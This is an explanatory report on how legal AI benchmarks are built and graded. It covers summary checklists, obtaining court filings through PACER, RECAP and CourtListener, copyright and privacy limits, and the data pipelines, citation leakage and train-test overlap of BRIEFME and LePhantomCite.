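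Some of the omissions may come from the instructions. The prompt gave the models the full checklist but also told them to avoid "being excessively long or overly detailed". On the longest cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries averaged 560 words, less than half the length of the experts' summaries and too short to include everything. But among the better models, the six proprietary ones, the correlation between summary length and overall score was close to zero.

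The longest cases also exceeded the context windows of most of the models, and the team truncated input that did not fit. A 200,000-token window holds at most about 40 percent of a 512,000-token case, so the score of a model with that window partly reflects documents it never received. Truncation cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1's window could hold every case, yet its recall on the longest ones was lower than that of either Claude model.

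Scores varied more between checklist items than between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name, but its median over the 26 items was 0.43. On three items about settlements it scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00. A filing date is a single value near the start of the record, whereas a settlement usually appears once, near the end, and may have many terms. Many of the lawsuits were still going on, so only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, which makes the settlement scores imprecise. The checklist's definitions may also lower scores. They class a deal as a decree if a judge has entered it as an order, and as a settlement otherwise. If the grader puts the same deal in different categories for the two summaries, the model loses credit in both.

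Reading in smaller portions helped models find more. A model went through the documents in order, in pieces of 16,000 tokens, and updated a checklist after each piece. Recall was 28.2 points higher on average than in the summaries by the five best models, a relative gain of 60 percent. The gain was 36.6 points for settlements and 13.9 for basic facts. Part of the gain comes from the format, since a checklist, unlike a summary, can be as long as necessary.

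The method also picked up more information that did not belong. In a separate experiment on 40 cases, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, read each case piece by piece and filled in 188 items that were empty in the human checklists. GPT-4.1, which read each case in one go, filled in 107 such items. Qwen3 missed only 15 items entirely, compared with 49 for GPT-4.1, but its overall checklist score was lower, at 38.8 against 46.9. Mistakes the model made on an early piece tended to stay on the list to the end.

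### How far the graders can be trusted

Language models did all the grading, so the team checked it with 160 hours of human annotation. The four annotators were undergraduates, not lawyers, which is reasonable for most of the work because it involved finding facts in summaries written for the general public. For 40 summaries, they went through the checklist item by item and produced 5,442 annotations. They also compared 150 pairs of answers, extracted 281 facts that were not on the checklist, and rated the style of 25 pairs of summaries.

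GPT-5 was the best of five models at extracting the checklist from a summary, scoring 72.2 against the human version. However, the annotators made that version by correcting GPT-5's own extractions, which probably favoured it. Three people who annotated the same summaries had an average agreement of 83.6 on this scale, so there was room for a better grader. The best grader for comparing list items had an F1 of 0.85, but the best one for single values agreed with the human majority only 74 percent of the time. A gap of a point or two between models is too small to rank them with confidence.

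The style score is the least reliable part of the evaluation. The best grader's kappa with the human ratings was 0.16, barely above chance, and the humans did not agree well with each other either. This has little effect on the ranking because style counts for only 10 percent of the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first under every weighting the team tried except style alone.

Dou and Xu also built an agent that fills in the checklist directly from the case documents, so that future tests would not depend on an expert's summary. It can list the documents, search them, read selected parts and revise its answers. Its best version used a separate agent for each of the 26 items and scored 43.5 against the human checklists. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9, but the agents used 36 percent fewer tokens. Some of the mismatch must come from true facts that the experts left out, but agreement is still too low for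 the agents' checklists to replace the human ones.

### The expert's summary as an answer key

An expert's summary is in one respect a better reference answer than a lawyer's citation, because the expert was trying to inform rather than to win. But it still reflects one person's choices about what to include, and it can be wrong. In Multi-LexSum's own example, a discrimination case against Ford, the company agreed to pay $8.55 million and adopt a new selection process for apprentices, according to the long summary. The one-sentence summary describes Ford as "paying $8.55m to redesign its selection process", which implies that the money was for the redesign. Clearinghouse writers also begin with a quick web search, so a reference summary may include background that is not in the documents.

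The checklist does not rank facts by how much they matter to a reader. If a summary of the bakery's case gave the wrong filing date, the mistake would probably not harm a new lawyer, who could correct it from the first line of the docket. If the summary left out a settlement that barred the bakery from suing again, the lawyer might spend weeks preparing a claim the client had already given up. The lawyer could not tell from a fluent summary that the settlement was missing, and would have to read the rest of the docket to find it.

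## Getting the filings: access, cost, copyright and privacy

The Clearinghouse had already collected the documents that went into Multi-LexSum and Gavel. Researchers without such an archive must get filings from the courts or from someone who has bought copies. Their budgets and the limits on what they may publish largely determine which cases end up in a test.

### The Supreme Court's free collection

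The Supreme Court posts the filings in its cases on its website for free. Woo and colleagues chose these briefs mainly for the quality of the legal reasoning, but also because many other courts' dockets require per-page fees or expensive subscriptions. The Supreme Court's site has no interface for automatic downloads, so they wrote a program to go through the case pages and collect the PDFs.

Visitors to the Court's site can look up a case by name or party but cannot search the text of the filings (Reitman, *RECAP Grows*, 2026). In November 2026 Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, released a free, searchable collection of filings going back to 2000. It covers more than a million docket entries, and new filings appear within minutes. Researchers can therefore collect briefs too recent for a model's training data on the day they are filed.

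Even with better search, Supreme Court briefs cover a narrow range of cases. According to Woo and colleagues, the Court's few cases lean towards constitutional and administrative law and away from ordinary contract disputes, and the Court does not hear questions of pure state law. The bakery's dispute is in federal court, but the meaning of its sales contract is a question of state law, so a benchmark of Supreme Court briefs would contain nothing like it. The lawyers who write these briefs are also unusually accomplished, so a model that handles their work well may have more trouble with a motion that an overworked lawyer wrote in an evening.

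### What PACER charges

Nearly every document that parties or judges file in the federal trial and appeals courts is on PACER. PACER charges ten cents a page for a brief, a motion or a docket sheet, and caps the charge at 30 pages, or $3. According to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026), the price will rise to 12 cents a page on January 1, 2027 and stay there for five years. The cap will then be $3.60.

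| | Until December 31, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per page | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| Most a user pays for one document | $3.00 | $3.60 |
| Quarterly total up to which a user pays nothing | $30 | $40 |

Fees for transcripts and searches by name have no cap, and a search that finds nothing still incurs the charge for one page. Judges' opinions are free, but users pay for the documents that contain the lawyers' side of a case.

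The docket sheet and three briefs in the bakery's appeal would cost at most $12, low enough for the courts to waive the fee. According to PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 75 percent of users pay nothing in a given quarter. Buying enough filings for a dataset costs far more. At the current cap, as many briefs as BRIEFME contains would cost up to $11,100, and Multi-LexSum's 40,000 documents up to $120,000, excluding any transcripts. The actual bills would be lower because opinions are free and many filings are short, but the team would also pay for the searches and docket sheets needed to find the documents. *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away* (Reitman, 2026) cites a 2016 Free Law Project estimate that buying everything on PACER would cost about $1 billion.

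The courts and their critics disagree about whether the fees are justified. According to U.S. Courts, the fees bring in about $147 million a year, and the increase will help pay for a more secure case-management system costing $700 million to $800 million over six years. Reitman, whose organisation campaigns for free access, cites 2017 expert testimony that commercial services could deliver all of PACER's data for about $227,000 a year. One of the two experts was Free Law Project's own director. The two sums are hard to compare because the courts' figure includes the system that receives and processes filings. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $125 million settlement with users who had sued over excessive fees. A bill to modernise the system, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4667* (2026), went to committee in June. Fix the Court (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects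 it to end public access fees.

Academic researchers can ask the courts to waive the fees. PACER's *Fee Exemption Request for Researchers* limits these waivers to defined scholarly projects of modest scope. Under PACER's *Application for Multi-Court Exemption from the Judicial Conference's Electronic Public Access Fees* (2025), applicants must also certify that they will not sell the data, transfer it or redistribute it on the internet. A team could therefore test models on briefs obtained this way and publish the scores, but it could not release the briefs for others to repeat the test. The ban on transfers might also cover sending the text to a company's model, but the form does not address this.

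### RECAP and CourtListener

Researchers can avoid the fees by using copies that other people have paid for. Free Law Project's *RECAP Suite* describes a browser extension that collects these copies. When a user buys a docket or document from PACER, the extension adds a copy to the RECAP Archive, where anyone can read it for free. Tens of thousands of people use the extension. Their contributions and Free Law Project's own data projects have brought the archive to tens of millions of documents, including every free opinion on PACER.

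For briefs, RECAP mostly holds what its users happened to need. Lawyers and journalists have reason to buy the filings in a famous lawsuit, but perhaps nobody with the extension has ever opened the docket of the bakery's case. Coverage can also be uneven within a case. If a user bought the manufacturer's motion for summary judgment but not the bakery's response, a test builder who needs both sides must buy the missing brief or drop the case. A larger sample from RECAP would have the same bias. To avoid it, a team could draw a random sample of cases from the Federal Judicial Center's Integrated Database, a free list of federal cases without their documents, and then buy only the filings that RECAP lacks.

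Free Law Project also runs CourtListener, a website that combines RECAP with a large collection of opinions and has an interface that programs can query. Woo and colleagues used this interface to get the cases their briefs cited. Hicks describes a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database. Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide* lists a connector that lets AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT search the site.

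Harvard's scans of court opinions end in 2018. For later decisions, Free Law Project has relied on about 200 programs that copy opinions from courts' websites. These copies lack the volume and page numbers that a decision gets only when it appears in a printed reporter (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). About 20 states avoid the problem by numbering their own decisions. For the rest, Free Law Project is scanning the printed reporters. It had scanned 200,000 pages by April 2026 and aimed to reach 2.5 million by the fall.

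Test builders use recent cases to avoid contamination, but those are the cases whose citations a program is least able to match. Pincites are even harder to match, because a copy without page numbers doesn't show which text is on the cited page. A program that checks citations against an incomplete database may also report a real case as invented.

### State courts and commercial suppliers

Hicks expects CourtListener to add dockets and filings from courts in five states soon. Until then, a team that wants large numbers of state cases will probably have to get them from a company that collects and sells court records. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) got a random sample of 102,721 civil cases this way for *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. The cases came from federal and state courts in 12 states, began between 1996 and 2022, and included 835,190 filings and court orders.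 The team used them to test how well a statistical model could predict, at each filing, whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

Even these records do not show how every case ended. If the manufacturer privately pays the bakery to drop its lawsuit, the docket may show only a dismissal. Lera and colleagues could not tell such cases from other dismissals, so they counted them as losses for the plaintiff. They counted 34 percent of the cases as settled, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the rate at about two-thirds. If two-thirds of their cases actually settled, about three-quarters of the plaintiffs they recorded as losing would have settled. This is a rough guess, because settlement rates vary widely by type of case and most state cases are unlike federal ones.

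When the model put the probability of a plaintiff loss above 90 percent, it was correct for 95 percent of the filings. Because of the coding, however, some of those "losses" may be cases in which the defendant paid. A lawyer who took the forecast at face value could advise a client to give up a claim that was worth money.

Leaving out state courts would introduce a different error. Lera and colleagues describe the state caseload as mostly routine, low-value claims, which companies often bring in bulk against people without lawyers. State cases were easier for their model to predict than federal ones. Benchmarks built from federal filings contain few such disputes, so they offer little evidence about the cases in which people without lawyers are most likely to turn to a chatbot.

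### Copyright in briefs

Judges' opinions are in the public domain, but publishers sometimes claim copyright in the editorial material they add. Palin describes a program called Blackletter that finds and removes this material from scanned books. Briefs by the federal government's own lawyers are free of copyright too. A private lawyer's brief is original writing, and the lawyer generally keeps the copyright after filing it.

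Anyone who copies such a brief without permission has to rely on fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In *White v. West Publishing* (2014), a lawyer sued the companies behind the two leading legal research services, Westlaw and LexisNexis, for putting the lawyer's briefs in their databases. A federal trial judge in New York ruled for the companies. The lawyer had written the briefs to serve a client, but the companies had added links and coding to make them part of a searchable research tool, which required copying them whole. The judge also found no market for licensing briefs that the copying could harm.

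A federal trial judge in California reached the opposite result in *Newegg v. Ezra Sutton* (2016). Newegg, an online retailer, had shared a draft of its appeal brief with Sutton, the lawyer for another defendant in the same patent case. Sutton filed a brief that copied much of it. The judge rejected the fair-use defence because Sutton had used the text for the same purpose as Newegg, to win the appeal.

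A benchmark looks more like the database in *White*, because its makers copy briefs to measure software, and few lawyers could expect to earn licence fees from that. A drafting tool that reproduced long passages of one lawyer's brief in another's would be closer to *Newegg*. But neither decision binds other courts, and neither judge was considering language models.

### Personal data and sealed documents

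The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require anyone who files a document to shorten Social Security and financial account numbers to the last four digits, birth dates to the year and children's names to initials. The court clerk does not have to check that they have done so. A filing can follow these rules and still name an adult plaintiff and describe the plaintiff's illness, debts or sexual assault.

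The rules also restrict online access to filings in Social Security benefits disputes and most immigration matters. Outsiders can read the docket and the judge's rulings online but must go to the courthouse for the other filings. A collection built from PACER will therefore have many decisions about disability claims and deportation but few of the parties' arguments. In any kind of case, a judge can seal a document or allow a public version with passages blacked out. The manufacturer might get such an order for its engineers' reports on the thermostat. A model's summary of the public record would then omit the evidence that decided the ruling, even if the model made no mistake.

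Lawyers sometimes redact a filing by covering words without deleting them from the file. In 2019 the lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, made this mistake, and readers could recover the hidden passages by copying and pasting them. Whether such text enters a dataset depends on how the program reads the PDF. Woo and colleagues used one that takes the text stored in the file, which would include anything under a black box. Lera and colleagues used optical character recognition, which reads the image of the page and would miss the covered text. If a court later replaces a faulty filing, datasets that have already copied it may still contain the hidden text.

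Henderson and colleagues faced these problems on a much larger scale when building *Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte training collection. They argued for following the rules courts and governments have worked out for different settings, rather than using crude filters such as deleting every name. In a civil case, for example, an adult's name usually stays in but a child's does not. The researchers kept the redactions already in their sources and showed that a model could learn from immigration decisions when to replace a name with a pseudonym.

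This approach suits legal text, since deleting all names would destroy case names such as *Leonard v. Pepsico*. But it also keeps any mistakes the lawyers made. The rules date from a time when people had to look up cases one at a time, and they may offer too little protection when a model is trained on millions of filings. Woo and colleagues also warn that legal documents may contain sensitive information and urge care in training models on them. *Pile of Law* adds to the contamination problem too, because it includes Supreme Court briefs. Some of the documents that test builders later used were therefore already in a public training set in 2022.

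### China and Canada

Chinese researchers can get judgments from a public website, China Judgments Online, but the parties' own filings are hard to obtain in bulk. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify what the two sides disagree about. The researchers had GPT-4o reconstruct each side's claim or defence from the judge's account of it. Legal experts then marked 1,303 disputed issues in 430 civil cases.

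The reconstructed filings are probably easier to work with than real ones. A judge who recounts the parties' arguments already knows which ones mattered, and may leave out the weak points and irrelevant grievances that fill many real complaints. In the bakery's case, a judge might reduce a 20-page complaint to two sentences about the liability clause and the thermostat, and a model would have little trouble naming the issues. A good score on LexIssue is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would handle a new lawsuit, before a judge has sorted out the arguments.

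In Canada, even judgments are hard to obtain in bulk. The country's law societies set up the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) in 2001 to put the law online for free. It now has more than three million documents and is the only free online source of decisions for many courts. But Wallace and Rehaag (2025) report in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* that CanLII claims copyright in the collection and that its terms forbid bulk downloads and access by programs, so researchers can read decisions on the site but can't download them in bulk to build a benchmark.

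Wallace and Rehaag direct Access to Algorithmic Justice, a project that has built an open alternative with more than 116,000 court decisions and 5,000 statutes. Researchers can download the whole collection or query it from a program. It is about 4 percent the size of CanLII's, so a search program may miss a Canadian precedent because the collection does not include it. It also contains only decisions and legislation, so Canadian researchers still have to use judges' opinions in place of lawyers' briefs, roughly as Mahari did in 2021.

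## 2025: turning Supreme Court briefs into test items

Woo and colleagues built BRIEFME, published in July 2025, from briefs that are free on the Supreme Court's website. The briefs were available there only as PDFs that lawyers had laid out for people to read, so the team had to identify which files were briefs, extract the text, and match each heading to its section and each citation to a case. A mistake at any of these steps can end up in a question or its reference answer. The team published enough detail, including some of the code, for readers to trace several kinds of mistake into the finished questions.

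### Finding the briefs

The team took docket numbers from FindLaw, a legal information website, and kept only cases argued between October 2017 and March 2024. The starting date fits the U.S. Supreme Court's own archive, where most filings since November 13, 2017 are available through each case's docket, according to the Court's *Where to Find Briefs*. Older filings are in subscription databases and a few libraries. Lawyers file their main briefs well before argument, so the collection is probably incomplete for the first few cases.

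A future benchmark could use much older filings. In April 2026 the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, put more than 125,000 Supreme Court records and briefs online (*U.S. Supreme Court Records and Briefs*, 2026). They span nearly two centuries, but most began as printed pages, which are harder to convert into clean text than a PDF from a word processor.

For each case, a program opened the docket page in an automated browser. The page has a table with one row per filing, each with a short description and links to the PDFs. The program kept rows that included "brief of", "reply of" or "brief amicus curiae", and skipped any that mentioned a motion or a supplemental letter.

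The pattern as printed misses amicus briefs filed jointly by several people or organisations, because the docket lists these with the Latin plural, "brief amici curiae of". For example, Woo and colleagues print part of the docket from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 abortion case, which includes a brief by two Catholic dioceses that the pattern would skip. If the team used exactly this version, BRIEFME lacks many briefs by groups of states, professors or members of Congress. This would not make any question wrong, but the benchmark would cover a narrower range of arguments than the Court receives.

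The pattern also matches briefs about whether the Court should take a case. One table of contents in the benchmark ends with a heading from that stage, "The questions presented warrant review". A model could produce such a stock phrase without understanding anything about the dispute.

The program downloaded 4,377 PDFs. After the team removed duplicates, files that were not briefs, and files too garbled to use, 3,753 briefs from 360 cases remained, with an average length of about 9,000 words.

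### Recovering the text

A PDF records where each character goes on the page but often not where words and paragraphs begin and end, so a program that extracts the text has to infer those boundaries from the gaps between characters. Woo and colleagues tried three open-source programs and chose pypdf2, which did best in their first tests. It still inserted random spaces inside words and garbled some special characters. For example, a curly apostrophe can come out as "‚Äô" when a program decodes it with the wrong character table. The team wrote a replacement rule for each such error they noticed.

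These rules do not fix stray spaces, and many remain in the finished questions. One passage about the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, contains "cri minal", "statut ory" and "le nity". Another has line-end hyphens ("recom- mended") and what seems to be a page number in the middle of a reference to an appendix ("Pet. App. 20 250a").

Current language models have little trouble reading past such errors, but the word-search formula BM25 counts whole words and cannot match "le nity" with "lenity". The errors therefore probably make word search look somewhat worse than it would on clean text, though nobody has measured by how much.

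### Extracting the headings

To find the table of contents, the program looked for phrases that usually come just before or after it, such as "Table of Authorities" and "Conclusion". The search allowed for a space between any two letters, so "TAB LE OF AUTH ORITIES" would still match. Because lawyers format their briefs differently, the team rewrote the patterns several times to match more briefs. The search could still cut a table short if one of its headings contained the word "conclusion".

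Woo and colleagues first hoped that a language model could pick out the headings in the briefs. In one example, from a brief about payments to college athletes, a Mistral model returned the three main headings but left out all five subheadings. The team then ran both GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and a pattern-based program. For every brief, one researcher compared both lists of headings with the original text and kept GPT-3.5's list if it matched exactly. Often it did not, and the researcher corrected the pattern-based list by hand, or copied the headings from the original if neither list was usable.

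This work made the headings much cleaner than the text beneath them. But one researcher checked thousands of tables, and the team does not report a second reader or an error rate. The researcher also compared the lists with text that a program had already extracted, and so could easily have missed a heading lost at an earlier step.

The table below follows one heading from the college-sports brief. Woo and colleagues print only the clean version, so the errors here are invented examples of the kinds they describe. A slash marks the end of a line.

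| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Text from the PDF | C. The NCAA‚Äôs compen sation caps / are essential to the tradi tion / of amateurism. ........ 9 |
| Broken characters replaced | C. The NCAA's compen sation caps / are essential to the tradi tion / of amateurism. ........ 9 |
| Lines joined | C. The NCAA's compen sation caps are essential to the tradi tion of amateurism. ........ 9 |
| Manual check | C. The NCAA's compensation caps are essential to the tradition of amateurism. |
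| Summarisation question | The model receives the text between this heading and heading II, and must write a heading for it. |
| Completion question | The model receives the table of contents with a blank at C, and must fill it in. |

In both questions, the reference answer is the heading from the manual check.

Joining the lines is tricky because the program must not merge separate headings. It removes a line break unless the next line begins with a number or letter that could introduce a heading, such as "II." or "C." If a long heading wrapped just before "D.C. Circuit", the program would mistake the second line for a new heading D. The researcher with the spreadsheet had to catch such mistakes.

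### Matching headings to sections

A summarisation question also needs the text under the heading. The program compared each heading with every line in the body of the brief and took the closest match as the start of the section. It used FuzzyWuzzy, a software library that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. An exact search would fail whenever the heading had a stray space in the body, but two stray spaces in the example's 74-character heading would lower a simple similarity score only from 100 to 99.

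The line closest in wording to a heading is sometimes the wrong match. If a lawyer repeats a heading in the summary of the argument, several pages before the section itself, the program may pair the heading with part of the summary. Since each section ends where the next one begins, a single bad match can spoil two questions. Woo and colleagues discarded the briefs with the most errors and report that random samples of the rest were correct, but they do not say how many sections they sampled.

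The published statistics suggest that some bad matches remain. The average section in the summarisation task has 840 words, but the longest has 35,713, even though the Court limits an entire merits brief to 13,000. Appendices do not count towards the limit, so the program probably treated a long appendix as part of the last section. A model would then have to write a heading for text that the lawyer's heading was not meant to describe.

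The team dropped sections of fewer than 25 words and headings of fewer than three. The heading rule removes "Security", for instance, but keeps "Interest of amicus curiae", the title of a standard part of an amicus brief. A persuasive heading for that section would share hardly any words with the reference answer.

Main headings pose a different problem, because the text directly beneath one is often a short introduction to the detailed argument under its subheadings. In the bakery's brief, the text under heading II might only say that the court should refuse to enforce the clause. The facts about the thermostat would be under the subheadings, which the benchmark treats as separate questions. A model can still write a good heading from the introduction, but it does so by shortening a summary rather than condensing a legal argument.

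### Linking citations to cases

For the third task, the program used eyecite, the citation finder Hou and colleagues also used for CLERC, to locate each case citation and replace it with a code. It then looked up each case on CourtListener by volume, reporter and first page, and added the full text to the retrieval corpus.

The program sometimes leaves part of the answer visible. One passage, about the government's power to keep state secrets out of court, cites *El-Masri v. United States* and *Jeppesen*. The program hides the full citation to *El-Masri*, but the name appears two sentences later in the phrase "El-Masri and Jeppesen held". For *Jeppesen*, eyecite recognised only the string of numbers, so the case name remains next to the blank. Shortened citations further down, such as "479 F.3d at 308", also remain because the program hides only full ones. In another passage, the blank starts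 in the middle of a case name, leaving "Puerto" in front of it.

A search program can exploit such remnants because opinions normally name the parties. It can also use quotations from the cited case, which accompany 16,697 of the citations, or about 18 percent. CLERC separated passages with quotations from those without, whereas BRIEFME mixes them.

When eyecite misses a citation entirely, the benchmark has one fewer question. Misreading a citation is worse. If a stray space turned "614 F.3d 1070" into "61 4 F.3d 1070", a program could read the volume as 4 instead of 614. The look-up would then fail or return the wrong case, and a model that found the right case would get no credit.

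Woo and colleagues do not report how many look-ups failed. The briefs contain 33,034 different citations, but the retrieval corpus has only 24,525 cases. Much of the difference arises because one decision can have several citations. But if some cases were missing from CourtListener and the questions about them stayed in the test, no search program could answer those questions, and every program's score would be too low.

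Other researchers inherit these problems when they reuse the data. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), for example, tests models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on material from BRIEFME.

### How LePhantomCite prepared its briefs

LePhantomCite, a newer benchmark, avoids some of these difficulties by using short excerpts instead of whole sections. It tests whether a model can spot false citations that its makers inserted into real briefs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) built it from briefs filed in the federal courts of appeals between 2012 and 2021, choosing those years to minimise the risk that a language model had written any of the originals.

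The 323 PDFs came from CourtListener, so the selection probably favours cases that people had a reason to buy from PACER. One of the cases is *Rentmeester v. Nike*, a photographer's lawsuit over Nike's Michael Jordan logo.

They extracted the text with olmOCR, which uses a language model that can process images to transcribe a picture of each page. This does not depend on how the PDF stores its characters, so it should avoid most of the stray spaces in BRIEFME. But the model may substitute a likely word for the one on the page, or misread a digit. A wrong digit does little harm when the task is to write a heading, but in a test of citation checking it turns a real citation into a false one that the answer key lists as correct.

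The answer key did contain such mistakes. After testing GPT-5, Liu and colleagues checked many of its apparent false alarms and found 17 real errors in the source text. One brief had "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659", and another had "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers attribute all 17 to the people who wrote the briefs. That is very plausible for the misspelled names, but the conversion could also have turned a 7 into a 1.

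They corrected the answer key for these errors. They also made another 22 doubtful passages optional, so a model gains credit for flagging one but loses nothing for not flagging it. They examined only passages that GPT-5 had flagged, so any error that GPT-5 missed is still in the key as a correct citation, and another model that flagged it would lose points.

Unlike Woo and colleagues, the researchers report how many look-ups failed. Of 27,949 different citations in the briefs, 2,854 (about one in ten) were not on CourtListener. Most of these were citations to Westlaw or Lexis, which assign their own numbers to decisions that never appeared in a printed reporter. The researchers left such citations unchanged and counted them as correct, so a program that treats them as invented will lose points for false alarms.

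At the same failure rate, about 3,400 of the 33,034 citations in BRIEFME would fail. The true figure is probably lower, because Supreme Court lawyers are likely to rely more on published decisions.

Liu and colleagues next discarded every brief with more than 200 citations, which left 279 briefs. The longest brief they had collected had over 1,000 citations in 193 pages. The cutoff makes the benchmark easier to manage, but it excludes the briefs in which an automatic checker would save the most work.

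The team divided the remaining text into excerpts in two steps. Ordinary sentence-splitting software may mistake the full stop in a legal citation, such as "v." or "F. Supp.", for the end of a sentence, so the team trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to recognise sentences in legal text. A larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, then grouped the sentences into passages on a single point.

This produced 5,648 passages. The team sampled 1,000 of them, from 245 briefs, after excluding tables of contents, lawyers' contact details and passages that cited no case. Nobody had to match headings to sections, which eliminates errors from that step. But a passage can begin just after the sentence that names a case, leaving a later reference such as "Id. at 815" (page 815 of the case just cited) with nothing to refer to.

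Another model, Qwen3-32B, identified the case name, legal point and any quotation for each citation. A program accepted its answer only if the same words appeared in the brief. This check excluded invented text, but the model could still select the wrong sentence. Woo and colleagues had applied a similar rule to GPT-3.5's headings, but a person did the comparison.

### The three tasks in BRIEFME

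The table shows the number of questions before a quality filter removed some from the first two tasks. Researchers use the training questions to teach a model the task, the development questions to adjust it, and the test questions to measure its performance.

| | Write a heading | Complete a table of contents | Find the cited case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18,642 | 3,377 | 72,868 |
| Development | 2,345 | 1,253 | 9,109 |
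| Test | 2,345 | 1,275 | 9,109 |
| Total | 23,332 | 5,905 | 91,086 |

The headings average 15 words, and the longest has 105. In the completion task, nearly all the missing headings come from the top level (2,751) or the lowest level (2,926) of a table of contents, and only 228 come from the middle. In the bakery's table, heading II is at the top, II.B is at the lowest level, and II.A is in the middle because it has two subheadings. The benchmark therefore offers little evidence about headings like II.A, which must support the point above and cover the points below.

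A harder version of the completion task leaves no blank, so the model must also work out where the heading is missing. The program renumbers the remaining headings to hide the gap. If it removed heading II from the bakery's table, II.A and II.B would become I.C and I.D. The renumbering does not seem to work perfectly. In an example from a brief about crimes against Native Americans, the lettering under Part I jumps from E to G where the program removed a heading. A model that detected the missing F could locate the gap without reading the argument.

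### What the training and test sets share

Woo and colleagues do not explain how they divided the questions between the training and test sets. BRIEFME has about ten briefs per case. Allies of the same party make similar arguments, and opponents discuss many of the same precedents. If briefs from one case appear in both sets, a trained model may do well because its training data covered much of the dispute.

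The team probably shuffled individual citations before splitting them. The citation questions divide into 80, 10 and 10 percent as exactly as whole numbers permit. Briefs differ in how many citations they contain, so a split by brief or by case would be unlikely to produce two sets of exactly 9,109. The heading questions also have development and test sets of equal size, which supports the same conclusion.

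The completion task looks different because it seems to be split by brief. Its training set has 3,377 questions, one per brief, which covers 90 percent of the 3,753 briefs. The other 376 briefs would then supply the 2,528 development and test questions, or nearly seven each, which is also the average number of sections in a brief. Nothing suggests that the team kept all the briefs from one case together in any of the three tasks.

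If the team assigned briefs to the completion sets at random, and a test brief had only two other briefs from the same case, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one of those two was in the training set. With nine others, it would be practically certain.

The examples in Woo and colleagues' paper show how similar such briefs can be. Two tables of contents come from the Supreme Court case over the death sentence of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers. Both are apparently from the government's briefs. Each has a heading for the claim that the trial judge handled jury selection properly and another for the claim that evidence about earlier murders in Waltham, Massachusetts, does not justify overturning the sentence, so a model trained on one brief would have an advantage when tested on the other.

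Some cases attract far more briefs than others. Abortion and the copyright dispute between Google and Oracle were prominent in an automatic analysis of topics in BRIEFME, which Woo and colleagues attribute to the number of briefs in those cases. The thousands of questions are therefore less varied than one might expect from their number.

The overlap between the training and test sets is greatest for citations, because questions from the same paragraph can end up in both. The passage about the rule of lenity cites three cases, so it produces three questions, each of which hides one citation and leaves the other two visible. If the question about *United States v. Davis* is in the test set and one of the others is in the training set, the training text shows the *Davis* citation that the test question hides.

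This affects only models trained on BRIEFME, and the effect on headings seems small. The LLM judge gave the five models that Woo and colleagues trained to write headings an average of 3.8 out of 5 on the unfiltered test questions. The average was the same on the 168 briefs from February 2025 or later, which come from cases too recent to be in the training set. The team did not repeat this check for citations, so some of a trained search model's advantage over an untrained one may come from having seen other parts of the same dispute.

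LePhantomCite has a similar weakness. It reserves 390 of its 1,300 entries for testing, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether they kept excerpts from the same brief in the same set. When they changed a case name or invented a citation, they made the same change throughout the brief, so an identical false citation could appear in both sets. This does not affect their own results, because they tested existing models without training them on the data. Anyone who trains a citation checker on the other 910 entries should first check whether any briefs appear in both sets.

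Test builders can prevent the problem by assigning all briefs from a case to the same set. For BRIEFME, a 10 percent test set would then cover only about 36 cases, and a single case with as many briefs as *Dobbs* could noticeably shift the scores.

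## Writing and completing headings, and grading them with a language model

Woo and colleagues based their main results for headings on an LLM judge, which rates each heading from 1 to 5 without seeing what the lawyer wrote. It also rated the lawyers' own headings, and it rated the best models of 2024 and early 2025 higher than lawyers who file briefs in the Supreme Court. The evidence that the judge can make this comparison reliably is much weaker than the evidence for the scores themselves.

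### The three heading tasks

In the summarisation task, the model must write a heading for a section of a brief. For the section on the rule of lenity, the lawyer wrote "The rule of lenity should be applied rigorously to mandatory minimum sentencing statutes". The section's opening lines describe the rule but not where the lawyer wants the Court to apply it, so a model has to read on to find its point.

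In guided completion, the model sees only the table of contents, with a marker where one heading is missing. Part II of the same brief concerns a law that punishes repeat offenders more harshly if they committed their crimes on different "occasions". Heading II.B is "Evading or Resisting Arrest Does Not Clearly Involve Multiple Different 'Occasions'", and II.A is missing. The lawyer's II.A makes the same claim about someone who enters several buildings in one day or night. A model can copy the sentence pattern from II.B, but it can't tell from the table which crime II.A is about, so a heading about a series of drug sales would fit just as well, even if the brief never mentions drugs.

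In realistic completion, no marker shows where a heading is missing. In the brief about crimes against Native Americans, Part I originally covered the history of federal law and Part II covered public safety today. The program removed the main heading of Part II and moved its three subheadings into Part I. A careful reader would notice that headings about a current safety crisis do not belong under one about statutes since the Founding, and suggest a new main heading above them. This task is closer to what a lawyer would want from a colleague reviewing a draft, because the lawyer does not know where the gap is.

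### What the judge rewards

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025, grades the headings. Woo and colleagues based its instructions on published guides to brief writing. Under these instructions, a good heading is a complete sentence of one to four lines that states a legal conclusion and gives a reason for it. It should be confident, specific to the case and preferably affirmative, and it should not order the court to do anything.

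| Rating | What it means in the summarisation task |
|---|---|
| 5 | States the conclusion and the specific reasons in persuasive language |
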